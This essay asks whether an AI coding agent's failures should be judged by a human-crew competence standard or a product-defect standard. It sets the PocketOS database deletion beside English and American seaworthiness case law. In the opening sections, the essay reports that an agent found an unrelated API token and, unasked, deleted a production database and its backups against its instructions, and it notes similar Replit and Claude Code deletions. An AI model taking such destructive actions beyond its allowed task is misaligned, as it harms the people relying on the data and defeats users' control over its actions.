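# Should an AI agent's failures be judged like an incompetent crew or like defective equipment?

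## What it means to judge an agent's failure

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Asked to fix a bug in a program, it opens files, runs commands and sends instructions to other computers until it finishes or gets stuck. Sometimes it does damage, for example by deleting a database or breaking a rule its user had set. People tend to judge such failures by one of two standards. Under the crew standard, they ask what a competent human in the same job would have done. Under the equipment standard, they ask whether the agent was defective or unfit for its intended use, regardless of what a human would have done. Both names come from shipping, where courts have long had to decide whether a loss at sea was caused by an incompetent crew, one careless act by a competent crew, sudden illness or faulty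 gear, because what the shipowner owed depended on the cause.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It lost its database on Friday, 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder, Jer Crane, posted the fullest account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day.

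Crane was using Cursor, a coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers can test changes without affecting customers. It ran into a credential mismatch, in effect a failed login, and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud provider Railway. To do that it needed an API token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also be used to delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single command, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the live production database that the rental firms depended on, along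 with its backups.

Crane then asked the agent why. In its reply, which he published as a confession, the agent went through the rules in its instructions and admitted to breaking every one. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not read Railway's documentation. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it wrote, "I decided to do it on my own."

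On Saturday morning, customers arrived at the rental firms, which had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old, so he spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate disaster backups off site, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable.

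Abdelwahab's post confirms most of the story, including the command, the token on the user's machine and the lack of any way to undo the deletion. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, limited to one workspace or one project. Abdelwahab concedes, however, that the process of creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. The reason for the deletion is less certain because it comes from the agent's own reply. The technology news site Futurism cautioned that an account based so heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis is not wholly reliable. A language model will write a plausible explanation of its conduct when asked, but nothing guarantees that the explanation matches what caused it.

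Similar failures happened before and after PocketOS. Fortune (2025) described how an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a user's production database during a freeze on all changes. Five months after PocketOS, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

### An employee's lapse or a product's gap

If we describe the agent as an employee, the PocketOS deletion is a case of bad judgement. A worker doing a small job in a test system is locked out, uses a key meant for something else, and destroys something she has not identified, without asking anyone. An investigator given this account would ask what she knew, what her instructions were and whether a competent colleague would have stopped.

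The rule that the agent quoted against itself forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them (git is the tool programmers use to track versions of their code). Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, but a competent engineer would hardly use that as an excuse. Anyone forbidden to destroy a code history unasked is obviously also forbidden to destroy a database unasked, and the agent drew the same inference in its reply afterwards. We would also consider a worker's record, to judge whether the failure was a lapse or something she would soon do again.

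If the agent is judged as a product, the failure in those nine seconds was a missing safeguard. Railway gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their minds, but gave no such period to a program that sent the same order through the API. Cursor's documentation described guardrails that could stop commands harmful to production environments, but they did not stop this one. An investigator who takes this view asks who could have built in a stop, at what cost, what the makers promised and what they warned of. What the agent "knew" hardly matters. The investigator treats the written rule as a component that failed rather than an order that someone disobeyed. Crane himself came round to this view of the rule, calling system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before it starts work, "advisory, not enforcing". An investigator who judges the agent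 like a crew member treats its confession as testimony, while one who judges it like equipment treats the confession as more output from the machine under examination, useful if it helps someone reproduce the fault.

The repairs also differ. Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, which protects its customers from both agents and tired engineers but doesn't change the model. Only tests of the agent could show whether it would go looking for a token again if it worked with another cloud provider and another stray token was within reach.

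People switch between the two descriptions, often within a few lines. The Replit user, whom Fortune names as Lemkin, wrote that he understood Replit to be "a tool, with flaws like every tool", and asked in the same post how anyone could use it if it "ignores all orders". Abdelwahab contrasts the agent with a human who notices a mistake, stops and asks for help, but he also attributes the deletion to a "next word predictor" doing what such machines do.

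Wording can also shift blame. Cooper told ABC News that the trouble came from a "rogue customer AI", a phrase that presents the agent as a disobedient worker and ties it to the customer. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He added that when companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed it following its instructions. Brinsa (2026) reports the speech in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* and notes that the PocketOS case fits Ferguson's account badly, because that agent broke its written rules, although it never went beyond the access its token gave it.

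Shipping law treats both an incompetent crew and defective equipment as making a ship unseaworthy. Seaworthiness is a ship's fitness for a particular voyage, and it covers the crew and documents as well as the hull and gear. A ship is unseaworthy if its engineer cannot run the engines, even if they are sound, or if a shaft is cracked, even if the engineer is good. A single careless act by a competent engineer does not make the ship unseaworthy. No court appears to have applied these rules to software agents. Applying them would be an argument by analogy, which may fail where an agent resembles neither a crew member nor a piece of equipment.

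### The people behind the agent

Software does not pay damages, so an inquiry into harm turns to people and companies. The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent. In the PocketOS case two firms fit that description, Anthropic, which trained the model, and Cursor, which built the agent around it. The deployer, whose counterpart at sea is the shipowner, is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and grants it access. Here that was PocketOS. Railway was neither developer nor deployer, though Crane thought its failures "arguably worse" than Cursor's. Brinsa finds the word "developer" too imprecise to support a whole analysis of liability, since a model maker, an application company and the customer can each control a different part of the chain, and the PocketOS case supports this.

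Crane blamed his suppliers, but much of the online reaction blamed Crane, as *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It is entirely this guy's fault") reported (Baba Aissa, 2026). The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly attributed the loss to a decision to give an AI agent access to production code. Crane's account differs somewhat, in that the agent was working in staging and reached production on its own. Still, somebody had left a token that gave access to production in a file the agent could read.

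*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes how American law connects such people with a harm. Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness, so a defendant who took every precaution may still have to pay. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities and to many claims over defective products.

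Vicarious liability is an employer's liability for wrongs that its employees commit in their work. If a taxi driver hits a pedestrian while carrying a fare, the pedestrian can sue the taxi company as well as the driver, no matter how carefully the company chose its drivers. An employer can also be liable for its own negligence in hiring or supervising employees. Gabison and Xian give the example of a shop that hires a known heavy drinker to make deliveries and may be liable if he assaults customers in their homes.

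### Conduct, care and payment

The dispute over PocketOS mixed three judgements that are better kept separate: whether the agent acted acceptably, whether the people behind it took enough care, and who should bear the loss. An agent can behave badly even when everyone around it was careful, for instance by finding a route to the live system that thorough testing missed. People can also be careless when the agent has done nothing wrong. Leaving a token with full permissions in a readable file is hazardous even if no agent ever opens the file.

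Under English law, someone may have to pay for harm an AI system causes even if they were not at fault. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge, issued a legal statement on unintended harms caused by AI. It does not bind the courts, but they are likely to consider it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises the statement's reasoning that vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable for the wrong. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot be liable for anything, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who negligently misuses AI. Some duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely, also remain with whoever owes them even when another party does the work. If an AI system causes the harm that the hospital had a duty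 to prevent, the hospital is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the system's use.

Gabison and Xian, by contrast, argue that in the United States, negligence with possible vicarious liability may suit agents better as they grow more autonomous, because their work then looks more like a service than a product. They also grant that agency law requires an agent to consent to act on a principal's behalf, which present AI agents cannot do, and that many scholars therefore prefer strict product liability. This disagreement is about who should compensate victims, and it leaves open what standard an agent's conduct should meet. One can hold that an agent did what no competent engineer would have done and still think that the rules for defective products should decide who pays.

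The Taskforce's lawyers do not single out one party to pay for the harm either. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that in most real examples the use of AI, or sometimes the decision not to use it, causes the harm, and that someone chose to deploy the AI being used. The law firm Pinsent Masons highlights another part of the statement, under which a developer is more likely to be liable for harm in a system's autonomous mode the more the system can do without human input. The PocketOS case does not fit neatly under either point, because Crane chose to use the agent, but it deleted the volume without his asking.

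Courts can also divide a loss. In the Taskforce's example, a driver follows a route planned by AI despite knowing that it leads through serious hazards and that another route would avoid them. A court would probably reduce the driver's damages. If Crane sued his suppliers under similar rules, they would presumably point to the token in the file. His customers, the rental firms, played no part in causing the loss. They would probably claim first against PocketOS under their contracts with it, and could leave others to judge the agent's conduct.

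### Fit to go on working, or answerable for the harm

Judging an agent can mean evaluating whether it is fit to keep working or deciding who is accountable for the harm. Crane treated these as separate questions, though he didn't say so. He contacted lawyers within two days of the deletion, and a few days later he told ABC News that he would "absolutely" keep using AI every day.

Settling a claim for harm and deciding whether an agent is safe to employ require different evidence. When Railway recovered the data, it reduced any claim PocketOS or its customers might have had, but the recovery has no bearing on the agent's safety. If the volume had been empty, there would have been no harm to compensate, but an evaluator would have had the same reason to worry.

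Evaluators can also rerun an event, which a court seldom can. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and measured their reliability separately from their average success. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their measures, outcome consistency, comes from repeating each task several times. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. It makes sense to give constant failure full marks because a deployer who knows that an agent always fails at a task can avoid giving it that task, a remedy that isn't available when the agent fails half the time.

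Rabanser and colleagues measure separately how often an agent breaks a constraint, such as a ban on destructive operations, and how severe those breaches are on a scale from 0 to 1. To get a safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a breach by the average severity and subtract the product from 1. If an agent wipes a production database once in every hundred tasks, and each breach has a severity of 1, it scores 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. Because an agent with such a high score can still do serious damage, they leave safety out of their overall average and consider any decline in it separately.

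## When English courts call a crew incompetent

A court deciding whether a ship's master was unfit for command usually has evidence from only one voyage, and sometimes from only one bad hour. English judges have still worked out in some detail what makes a crew incompetent and how much a single failure can prove.

### The prudent owner

Shipowners have long promised both a fit crew and fit equipment. *The Obligation of Seaworthiness* (Girvin, 2017) quotes a 1531 charterparty (a contract for the hire of a ship) in which the owner of the Cheritie promised masts, sails, anchors and ropes, along with eleven "good and able maryners". In his 1802 treatise, Charles Abbott also required both a sufficient ship and people "of competent skill and ability to navigate her".

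Courts apply the prudent-owner test to crews and hulls alike. A ship is unseaworthy if a prudent owner who knew about the defect would have insisted on putting it right before she sailed. The Centre for Maritime Law, in its commentary *Unity Ship Group SA v Euroins Insurance JSC (The Happy Aras)* (2026), quotes the version in T. G. Carver's textbook of 1900, under which the ship need not be perfect but must be as fit as a careful owner would require for that voyage, given everything likely to happen on it. A crew that can manage a coastal trip in summer may be unfit to take the same ship across the Atlantic in winter.

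Because the imaginary owner knows about the defect, the real owner cannot defend the ship by claiming not to have known. In Carver's words, "ignorance is no excuse". What the real owner knew or could have found out becomes relevant at a second stage. Under the Hague Rules, an international code that many shipping contracts adopt, the owner of an unseaworthy ship can still escape liability by proving due diligence, meaning that it took reasonable care to make the ship seaworthy. This duty applies "before and at the beginning of the voyage", so an engineer who is fit at departure but becomes unfit at sea does not make the ship unseaworthy in retrospect.

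Whether a court calls a crew careless or incompetent can decide who bears a loss, because the Hague Rules excuse a carrier for its crew's negligent navigation (the nautical fault exception) but not for failing to take due care to provide a competent crew. White, in *The Human Factor in Unseaworthiness Claims*, cites a 1994 official inquiry that attributed about four fifths of marine accidents to human error. If every such error showed incompetence, the exception would hardly ever apply. White also notes that relatively little case law addresses the human side of seaworthiness, so courts rely mostly on a few rulings.

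### Five kinds of unfitness

Lawyers usually call these rulings by the name of the ship. The fullest list of the causes of incompetence comes from Mr Justice Cresswell's 2002 judgment in *The Eurasian Dream*. The Admiralty Court quoted it at length in *Unity Ship Group S.A. v Euroins Insurance JSC* (2026), the case of the Happy Aras. Cresswell distinguished incompetence from negligence and said it could come from a lack of ability, training, knowledge about the particular ship, willingness to do the job properly, or physical or mental capacity. He cited no case for lack of ability, which presumably covers an officer who could not do the job however good the training.

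In the Eurasian Dream case, Cresswell dealt with a poorly trained crew. According to the CML CMI Database, a collection of digests of shipping judgments, the ship was a car carrier that caught fire in 1998 while dock workers were refuelling and jump-starting vehicles in the same area. Someone had poured fuel into the carburettor of a car that would not start. The fire was small at first, but nobody used an extinguisher. The ship's managers had not properly drilled the crew to respond quickly, and neither the master nor the crew understood the hazards of carrying vehicles. But some of the extinguishers were defective, the crew had too few radios, and the ship carried a great deal of obsolete paperwork but not the manual that forbade such refuelling. Cresswell found the ship unseaworthy in her equipment, her crew and her documents, so the crew standard and the equipment standard can both apply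 to the same fire.

A master can be excellent in general and still unfit to command one particular ship. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, considered such a master in *The Clan Gordon* (formally *Standard Oil Co. of New York v. Clan Line of Steamers, Ltd*, 1923). The Clan Gordon was a "turret" ship, a type whose unusual hull lost its ability to right itself at a smaller angle of heel than an ordinary hull. After another turret ship capsized, the builders warned owners that such a vessel, fully loaded with a uniform cargo, needed water in its ballast tanks. The owners of the Clan Gordon never passed this warning on to its master, Captain M'Lean. Two days out of New York, he pumped 290 tons of water out of the ballast tanks, thinking the ship would sail better without it. The ship capsized in a calm sea when the helm moved.

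Everyone accepted that M'Lean was competent and experienced. The Lords still held the owners liable for failing to make the ship seaworthy, because she was safe only with ballast and they had not told her master. Viscount Haldane said that M'Lean could not have guessed at a danger that only scientific calculation would reveal. Similar ships had completed voyages without ballast, but he said, "That may have been their good fortune." Lord Atkinson saw no difference in principle between a "disabling want of skill" and a "disabling want of knowledge", and later judges have used both phrases.

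The case is comparable to PocketOS only as an analogy. M'Lean's owners had a warning and kept it from him, and he had no way of discovering the danger himself. PocketOS's founder had no such warning, and the agent could have read Railway's documentation. *The Clan Gordon* would therefore count most heavily against a deployer that knew of a hazard and left it out of the agent's instructions. It is a weaker excuse for an agent that could have checked.

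A competent crew may need to know the ship's own piping. In *The Farrandoc*, a 1967 Canadian case summarised by the Centre for Maritime Law, an engineer new to the vessel opened the wrong valve while pumping and let water into the cargo. But in *The Arctic Hooper* (2003), also a Canadian case, a master's limited experience of towing lumber did not amount to a disabling want of knowledge or skill.

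Unwillingness fits the ordinary meaning of incompetence least well. In *The Makedonia* (1962), a ship broke down in mid-Atlantic with water in her fuel and too little feed water for her boilers, and salvors towed her to the Azores. *Incompetence vs Negligence*, an article in a trade magazine, describes how the chief engineer had managed the fuel tanks so badly that the ship developed a list and several tanks could not be pumped. He had the proper certificates and had got the job after a short interview. Mr Justice Hewson was surprised to hear that the company spent only about five minutes hiring a chief engineer, no longer than it spent hiring an oiler.

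One of the barristers argued that failing to apply one's skill had nothing to do with competence, though he allowed an exception for drunkenness in some cases. Hewson saw no real difference between a drunk engineer and one with a "disabling lack of will", because "the result is the same, or may be". This makes the crew standard easier to extend to software. If the reasoning carries over, an agent that has the skill but reliably fails to use it can be called unfit without anyone having to decide whether it "wanted" to obey its instructions.

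The plainest examples of incapacity involve drink. In *Moore v Lunn* (1923), the master and chief engineer were both "habitual drunkards". In *Hong Kong Fir Shipping Co Ltd v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha Ltd* (1961), the Court of Appeal recounted that the chief engineer of the Hongkong Fir was also addicted to drink and repeatedly neglected his duties, but the ship had other problems too. She was 25 years old when her new owners handed her over to charterers at Liverpool in February 1957. Her engines were in reasonably good condition, but at that age they needed an experienced, careful and large enough staff. The previous owners had employed seven engineers and eight ratings. The new owners supplied five engineers, three fitters and seven greasers, the same total but with two fewer engineers. The voyage to Osaka should have taken about two months but took more than three.

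Mr Justice Salmon, who tried the case, found the ship unseaworthy all the way from Liverpool to Osaka, where the owners finally gave her a proper engine-room staff. He also put the prudent-owner test into the form that courts now use for crews, which is whether a reasonably prudent owner who knew the relevant facts would have let this ship sail with this master and crew, given their knowledge, training and instruction. The test applies to a particular crew on a particular ship, because the same men might have coped with newer engines and better men would have coped with the old ones. The charterers had cancelled the contract because of the delays, but they had no right to, since owners can usually cure a defect of this kind. A finding that a crew is unfit may therefore lead only to a change of crew.

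### Illness and sudden collapse

There is little authority for counting illness as incompetence. Cresswell cited two cases on incapacity, *Moore v Lunn* and *Rio Tinto Company, Ltd. v. The Seed Shipping Company, Ltd* (1926), in Lloyd's Law Reports. In the second, the master had fallen ill after striking his head on the deck, the ship stranded and her cargo was lost. The plaintiffs alleged that he was incompetent, but Mr Justice Roche held that whatever incompetence there was was not enough to make the ship unseaworthy. The case leaves room for a court to treat a sick master as unfit, but it is not an example of a court doing so.

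When a master is ill or injured, the prudent-owner test depends first on when the condition began. A master who falls on his third day at sea was fit when the owner sent him out, so a prudent owner would have had nothing to put right. A master who is already concussed before sailing can make the ship unfit even if nobody has noticed, because under the test the prudent owner is assumed to know about the concussion. The real owner may then try to show that reasonable care would not have revealed it. Whether anyone knew of the condition therefore matters to that excuse, but hardly at all to whether the ship was fit.

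How long a condition lasts matters mainly as evidence of when it began. A habitual drinker may be sober on the morning his ship sails, but he already has the habit, and an owner who knew about it would find someone else. A short-lived condition could also count if it was present when the ship sailed. Most exhausted crews would recover after a few good nights' sleep, yet *Project Martha crew fatigue and the implications for a vessel's seaworthiness*, an article on Mondaq, discusses them in terms of the same test.

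*The "St. Angus"* (1938), also in Lloyd's Law Reports, concerned a collapse that nobody foresaw. The St Angus was heading down the Thames with her master at the wheel, alone in charge of navigation, when he fainted from food poisoning. The wheel turned to starboard as he fell, and the ship ran across the river into the Hartford, which was moored at a buoy off Greenhithe. The owners of the St Angus pleaded inevitable accident. Because this was a claim between two ships after a collision, the question was whether reasonable maritime care and skill could have prevented the accident, and the prudent-owner test did not apply.

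A Canadian ruling, *The Poplar Bay Steamship Co. v The Ship Charles Dick* (1925), required a defendant making this plea to identify the cause, or every possible cause, and to show that ordinary care could not have avoided the result. Even if the master let go of the wheel because he fainted through no fault of his own, the defendant would still have to explain why nobody else was close enough to take it. A similar point could arise over seaworthiness, since a ship may depart with a healthy master but too few people on the bridge to cope if he falls ill.

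Minds can also fail suddenly. *Good Faith and Good Seamanship*, a note in Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly, describes a seaman who ran amok, knifed four officers and crew, opened the valves and sank his ship. Nobody argued that this alone proved he had been unfit beforehand. The court looked for earlier deviant behaviour and found none. He might simply have snapped. An extreme act may therefore be very weak evidence of a person's condition when the ship sailed.

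### What one incident can prove

The owners of the Star Sea tried to turn that kind of caution into a rule that only a series of failures could show incompetence. In May 1990, two days after the ship left Nicaragua for Zeebrugge, an engineer's oxyacetylene torch started a fire in the engine-room workshop, according to the House of Lords in *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001). Attempts to use extinguishers failed because of the smoke. The master waited about two and a half hours before using the carbon dioxide system, which is designed to smother a fire with gas, but it failed to put the fire out. The ship became a constructive total loss, meaning that she was no longer worth saving. The insurers refused to pay, partly on the ground that the master had been incompetent.

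The Court of Appeal rejected their rule in 1997. Lord Justice Leggatt said that a judge may sometimes infer a person's disabling lack of knowledge from one incident, and the trial judge had done so here because the master did not understand the gas system. But the court also accepted that one mistake, or even more than one, does not necessarily make someone incompetent, since anyone can make a mistake. It did not define when a single incident is enough.

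The two halves of the ruling are consistent because some mistakes have fewer possible explanations than others. A master who mishandles his main defence against an engine-room fire, when he has every reason to get it right, has probably never learned how it works. If so, he did not know when he sailed either, and he would have failed again at the next fire. A missed turn has many more possible explanations, most of which would no longer apply the next day. Ignorance is therefore easier to prove from a single incident than habitual carelessness, for which a court will usually want to see a pattern.

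*Incompetence vs Negligence* draws a sharper line, on which a negligent seafarer can do the job but fails on one occasion, while an incompetent one "will always fail" to meet the standard. That test is too strict, because even a habitual drunkard has good days, and the engineers of the Makedonia got the ship as far as mid-Atlantic. Hewson spoke of a "wide gulf" between casual negligence and inefficiency, which allows for someone who fails often enough to be unfit, but not every time.

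The insurers of the Star Sea proved that its master was incompetent, but they still lost. Their defence also required the owners to have been privy to the unseaworthiness, which meant at least suspecting it and choosing not to look. Lord Clyde found nothing to suggest that the owners had suspected any incompetence in the master, "let alone" in the respect that mattered.

### An hour on the Happy Aras

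The most recent of these cases shows most fully how a court gets from one accident to a finding of incompetence. At 20.58 on 20 March 2023 the Happy Aras, a small bulk carrier built in 1990, ran aground on the Datça peninsula in south-western Turkey. She was on the eighth day of a voyage from Reni in Ukraine to Mersin in Turkey, carrying soya beans. The owner declared general average, a rule under which everyone with property at stake in a voyage shares the cost of saving it, and claimed about $1.27 million from the cargo's insurer. The insurer refused to pay, saying that the master was incompetent.

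The master had come on watch at 20.00. The officer he relieved had not recorded the ship's position as the passage plan required, and the master seems not to have commented on it. He turned south early, cutting a corner, and did not log the change. The plan required a position fix every ten minutes on the next leg, but he recorded none. Probably before the next waypoint, he sent the lookout below to make tea. The ship's safety rules allowed a person to keep watch alone only in daylight, and by 20.18 it was too dark to see the horizon.

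At about 20.35 the ship reached the waypoint where she should have turned south-west, but she kept going south. Over the next 23 minutes she covered some three and a half nautical miles towards a headland nearly 280 metres high. The master should have seen it from the bridge, and it would have shown clearly on the radar, but he cannot have been keeping a lookout or watching the radar. He appears not to have set the radar to warn him if the ship strayed from her track or came too close to land.

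The bridge also had a watch alarm. Someone has to respond to it every three to twelve minutes, or it sounds louder and louder warnings that alert the rest of the crew. In the 58 minutes of the master's watch, it would have required at least four responses. Captain Ivanov, the owner's expert, suggested that the master had grown so used to the alarm that he acknowledged it automatically. Admiralty Registrar Davison, who tried the case, considered this explanation conjecture but found that the master had effectively ignored the alarm. The ship hit the shore without turning or slowing down.

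Afterwards, the deck log had an entry for a change of course at 20.05, written over an earlier entry, and the engine log had entries for the engine stopping at 20.35 and then going full astern. Data from the ship's tracking transponder contradicted both logs. Davison found the entries false and thought the engine-log entries were meant to deflect blame.

The owner's barrister argued that these were isolated errors that fell short of incompetence under Hewson's distinction. The experts on both sides agreed that any professional can make a series of mistakes, or have a "bad day". Ivanov described a New York pilot with 20 years' experience who ordered a hard turn to starboard too early, and only the crew's quick reaction averted a disaster. He also pointed out that the Happy Aras had already come through a canal, the Bosphorus and the Dardanelles on this voyage.

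Davison was not persuaded. He wrote that the errors were "numerous and egregious" and together amounted to "a complete dereliction of duty". He gave particular weight to the fact that the master had removed many of the checks intended to catch his mistakes. The pilot in Ivanov's story had an alert crew around him when he erred, but the master of the Happy Aras had sent his lookout away and let the alarm become a formality, so nothing remained to correct him when he missed the turn. Captain Simpson, the insurer's expert, said his rule of thumb was whether he would be happy to sail on the ship to the next port, and that with this master "I really would use every excuse in the book not to". Davison treated this as a surveyor's way of stating the prudent-owner test.

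The master had to be unfit when the ship left Reni, but nearly all the evidence came from a single evening a week later. The finding therefore depends on inferring his earlier unfitness from that evening, an inference the judgment leaves largely unstated. For some of the failures, the inference is easy to accept. Neither the master nor the officer before him had been plotting positions, which suggests that the ship was usually run this way, and if Ivanov was right about the alarm, the master had been dismissing it for some time. The false entries are weaker evidence, since a capable officer who has just wrecked his ship may also lie, but they do give an owner good reason not to trust the rest of his records.

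Illness or exhaustion might have led to a different finding, but the owner called no evidence from the master or any of the crew. A sudden faint, like that of the master of the St Angus, would have explained the missed turn and the unwatched radar, but less easily the alarm that someone kept silencing. Davison did not say which of Cresswell's five categories the master belonged in. The master had his certificates and had worked for the owner for three years, so lack of will seems the closest fit. A prudent owner would not have needed to know the category before replacing him. The owner lost on the master's competence and could not prove due diligence either, so its claim failed.

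The insurer had also attacked the passage plan. Both experts found fault with it, and Simpson thought it should have marked no-go areas around the peninsula and limited how far the ship could stray from her track. Davison held that the plan did not, on its own, make the ship unseaworthy. HFW's *Seaworthiness starts with the crew*, a law firm's briefing on the case, wrongly says the court accepted that it did. The experts agreed that the ship would not have run aground if the master had followed the plan, despite its defects. But Davison added that such a basic plan had placed a greater burden on the master to do his own job competently.

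## Defective equipment, isolated mistakes and who pays

The owner of the Happy Aras could have won, even with an incompetent master, by proving that it had taken reasonable care to provide a competent one. An American shipowner has no such defence against an injured sailor who shows that the ship was unfit and that this caused the injury. Claims over cargo follow other rules, even in American courts, so the same broken part can leave a shipowner liable to an injured sailor but not to the owner of the cargo.

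### A slippery rail

The trawler Racer returned to its home port of Boston on 1 April 1957 after ten days in the North Atlantic. A crewman named Mitchell spent the morning helping to unload fish spawn. He then changed his clothes and stepped onto the ship's rail to reach a ladder on the pier, as the crew usually did. Slime and fish waste covered ten or twelve feet of the rail, and he slipped and fell.

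Mitchell claimed maintenance and cure, the wages and medical care that sick and injured sailors have been owed under sea codes since about 1150. He also sued for negligence under the Jones Act of 1920, which makes a shipowner liable for its employees' carelessness, including that of the injured sailor's shipmates, and for unseaworthiness, claiming that the slime had made the ship unfit. The trial judge told the jury that Mitchell could win on negligence or unseaworthiness only if the slime had been there long enough for the owner to learn of it and remove it. The jury awarded him only maintenance and cure.

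In *Mitchell v. Trawler Racer, Inc.* (1960), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that that instruction was wrong about unseaworthiness. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the owner's duty was absolute, continued after the ship left port, and covered temporary conditions as well as permanent ones. Mitchell did not have to prove that the owner knew about the slime. But the owner only had to provide a ship reasonably fit for its intended use, not an "accident-free ship". Mitchell got a new trial on whether the slimy rail met that standard.

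An earlier case, *Seas Shipping Co. v. Sieracki* (1946), shows how strict the duty was. A shackle supporting a ten-ton boom broke because of a forging flaw that had been there since the ship was built. The trial court found that the owner had not been careless in failing to discover the flaw, but the owner still had to compensate the injured longshoreman, because the duty also covered dock workers at the time.

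Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting in Mitchell's case, traced the rule to a 1922 decision about a can labelled "coal oil" that someone had filled with gasoline. The Court had declared in a few lines that the ship was unseaworthy regardless of negligence, citing only cases about cargo. Frankfurter thought a strict duty made sense at the start of a voyage, because an owner can inspect and repair the ship in its home port. A determined search there will miss few defects, and the owner can make its suppliers bear the cost of those. At sea there are fewer ways to fix anything, and people whose lives depend on the ship are likely to take every reasonable precaution already, so he expected a strict duty there to insure sailors but not make them safer.

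Justice John Marshall Harlan, also dissenting, objected that nobody had told the owner what it should have done differently. He would have held the owner liable if Mitchell had shown that a properly equipped trawler would have offered another way to unload fish or get ashore. This resembles what someone must show when claiming that a product was badly designed. Under the majority's rule, an injured sailor need not propose a better design or prove how long a hazard had existed, which may be hard for someone who never noticed it.

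### A dangerous shipmate

Five years before Mitchell's case, the U.S. Supreme Court had applied the strict duty to a member of the crew in *Boudoin v. Lykes Brothers Steamship Co., Inc* (1955). The case arose from a drinking party on the freighter Mason Lykes in November 1949. Manuel Gonzales, a deck maintenance man, went to the room of an oiler named Boudoin and took a bottle of brandy from under the bed. When Boudoin woke up, Gonzales attacked him with the bottle. The trial judge found that Gonzales soon returned with a large knife, meaning to use that too. He then threatened the mate and tried to get into the sick bay. Later that day he left the ship against orders and came back with more liquor, and the captain put him in irons.

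Justice William Douglas saw no reason to treat the crew differently from the ship and her gear. He wrote that a sailor prone to assaulting others might be deadlier than a rope with a weak strand. He adopted Judge Learned Hand's test, which requires a seaman to be "equal in disposition and seamanship to the ordinary men in the calling". Ordinary sailors sometimes fight and get drunk, so the shipowner is not liable for every brawl. But the trial judge was entitled to find that Gonzales was violent enough to endanger everyone who worked with him.

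Disposition is separate from skill, and Gonzales may have been good at deck maintenance. The evidence about his disposition came mostly from one night and the few days after it, as in the English cases where judges inferred incompetence from a single incident. The shipping company apparently judged him less harshly, since he later served on its ships again.

Sudden illness is harder to classify. Demarest (1972), in *Unseaworthiness and Operating Negligence*, argued that an owner is liable even for physical and psychological defects in its crew that it could perhaps never have discovered. Because the duty continues at sea, one could argue that a seaman who becomes dangerously ill during the voyage makes the ship unfit from that moment. *Herman J. Holmes v. Mississippi Shipping Company, Inc* (1962), decided by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court for part of the southern United States,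 gives some reason to doubt this. Holmes, a seaman, wounded himself after a mental illness that apparently came on suddenly. The court contrasted him with Gonzales. Nothing in the claims suggested a vicious nature, and according to the ship's master, Holmes had been normal and worked efficiently up to the day he was hurt. His case was about his own injury, so it does not settle whether a shipmate injured by someone in that state could recover damages.

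### One careless movement of a winch

By 1970, lower courts disagreed about whether a single careless act could also make a ship unseaworthy. The case that settled the question involved a longshoreman named Usner, who was loading the Edgar F. Luckenbach at New Orleans. He stood on a barge beside the ship, fastening bundles of cargo to a sling that a winch operator lowered to him. Once, the sling stopped out of reach, and Usner signalled for more rope. The operator, another longshoreman, lowered the sling too far and too fast, and it knocked Usner down. The winch and sling worked properly before and afterwards.

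In *Usner v. Luckenbach Overseas Corp.* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the ship had not been unseaworthy. Stewart, again writing for the majority, said that unseaworthiness "is a condition", and that how the condition came about is irrelevant. Defective gear, an unfit crew, too few people on a task or badly stowed cargo can make a ship unseaworthy. Usner's injury had come only from another person's isolated act of negligence. Stewart thought that if one such act could make a ship unseaworthy, the distinction between negligence and unseaworthiness would disappear.

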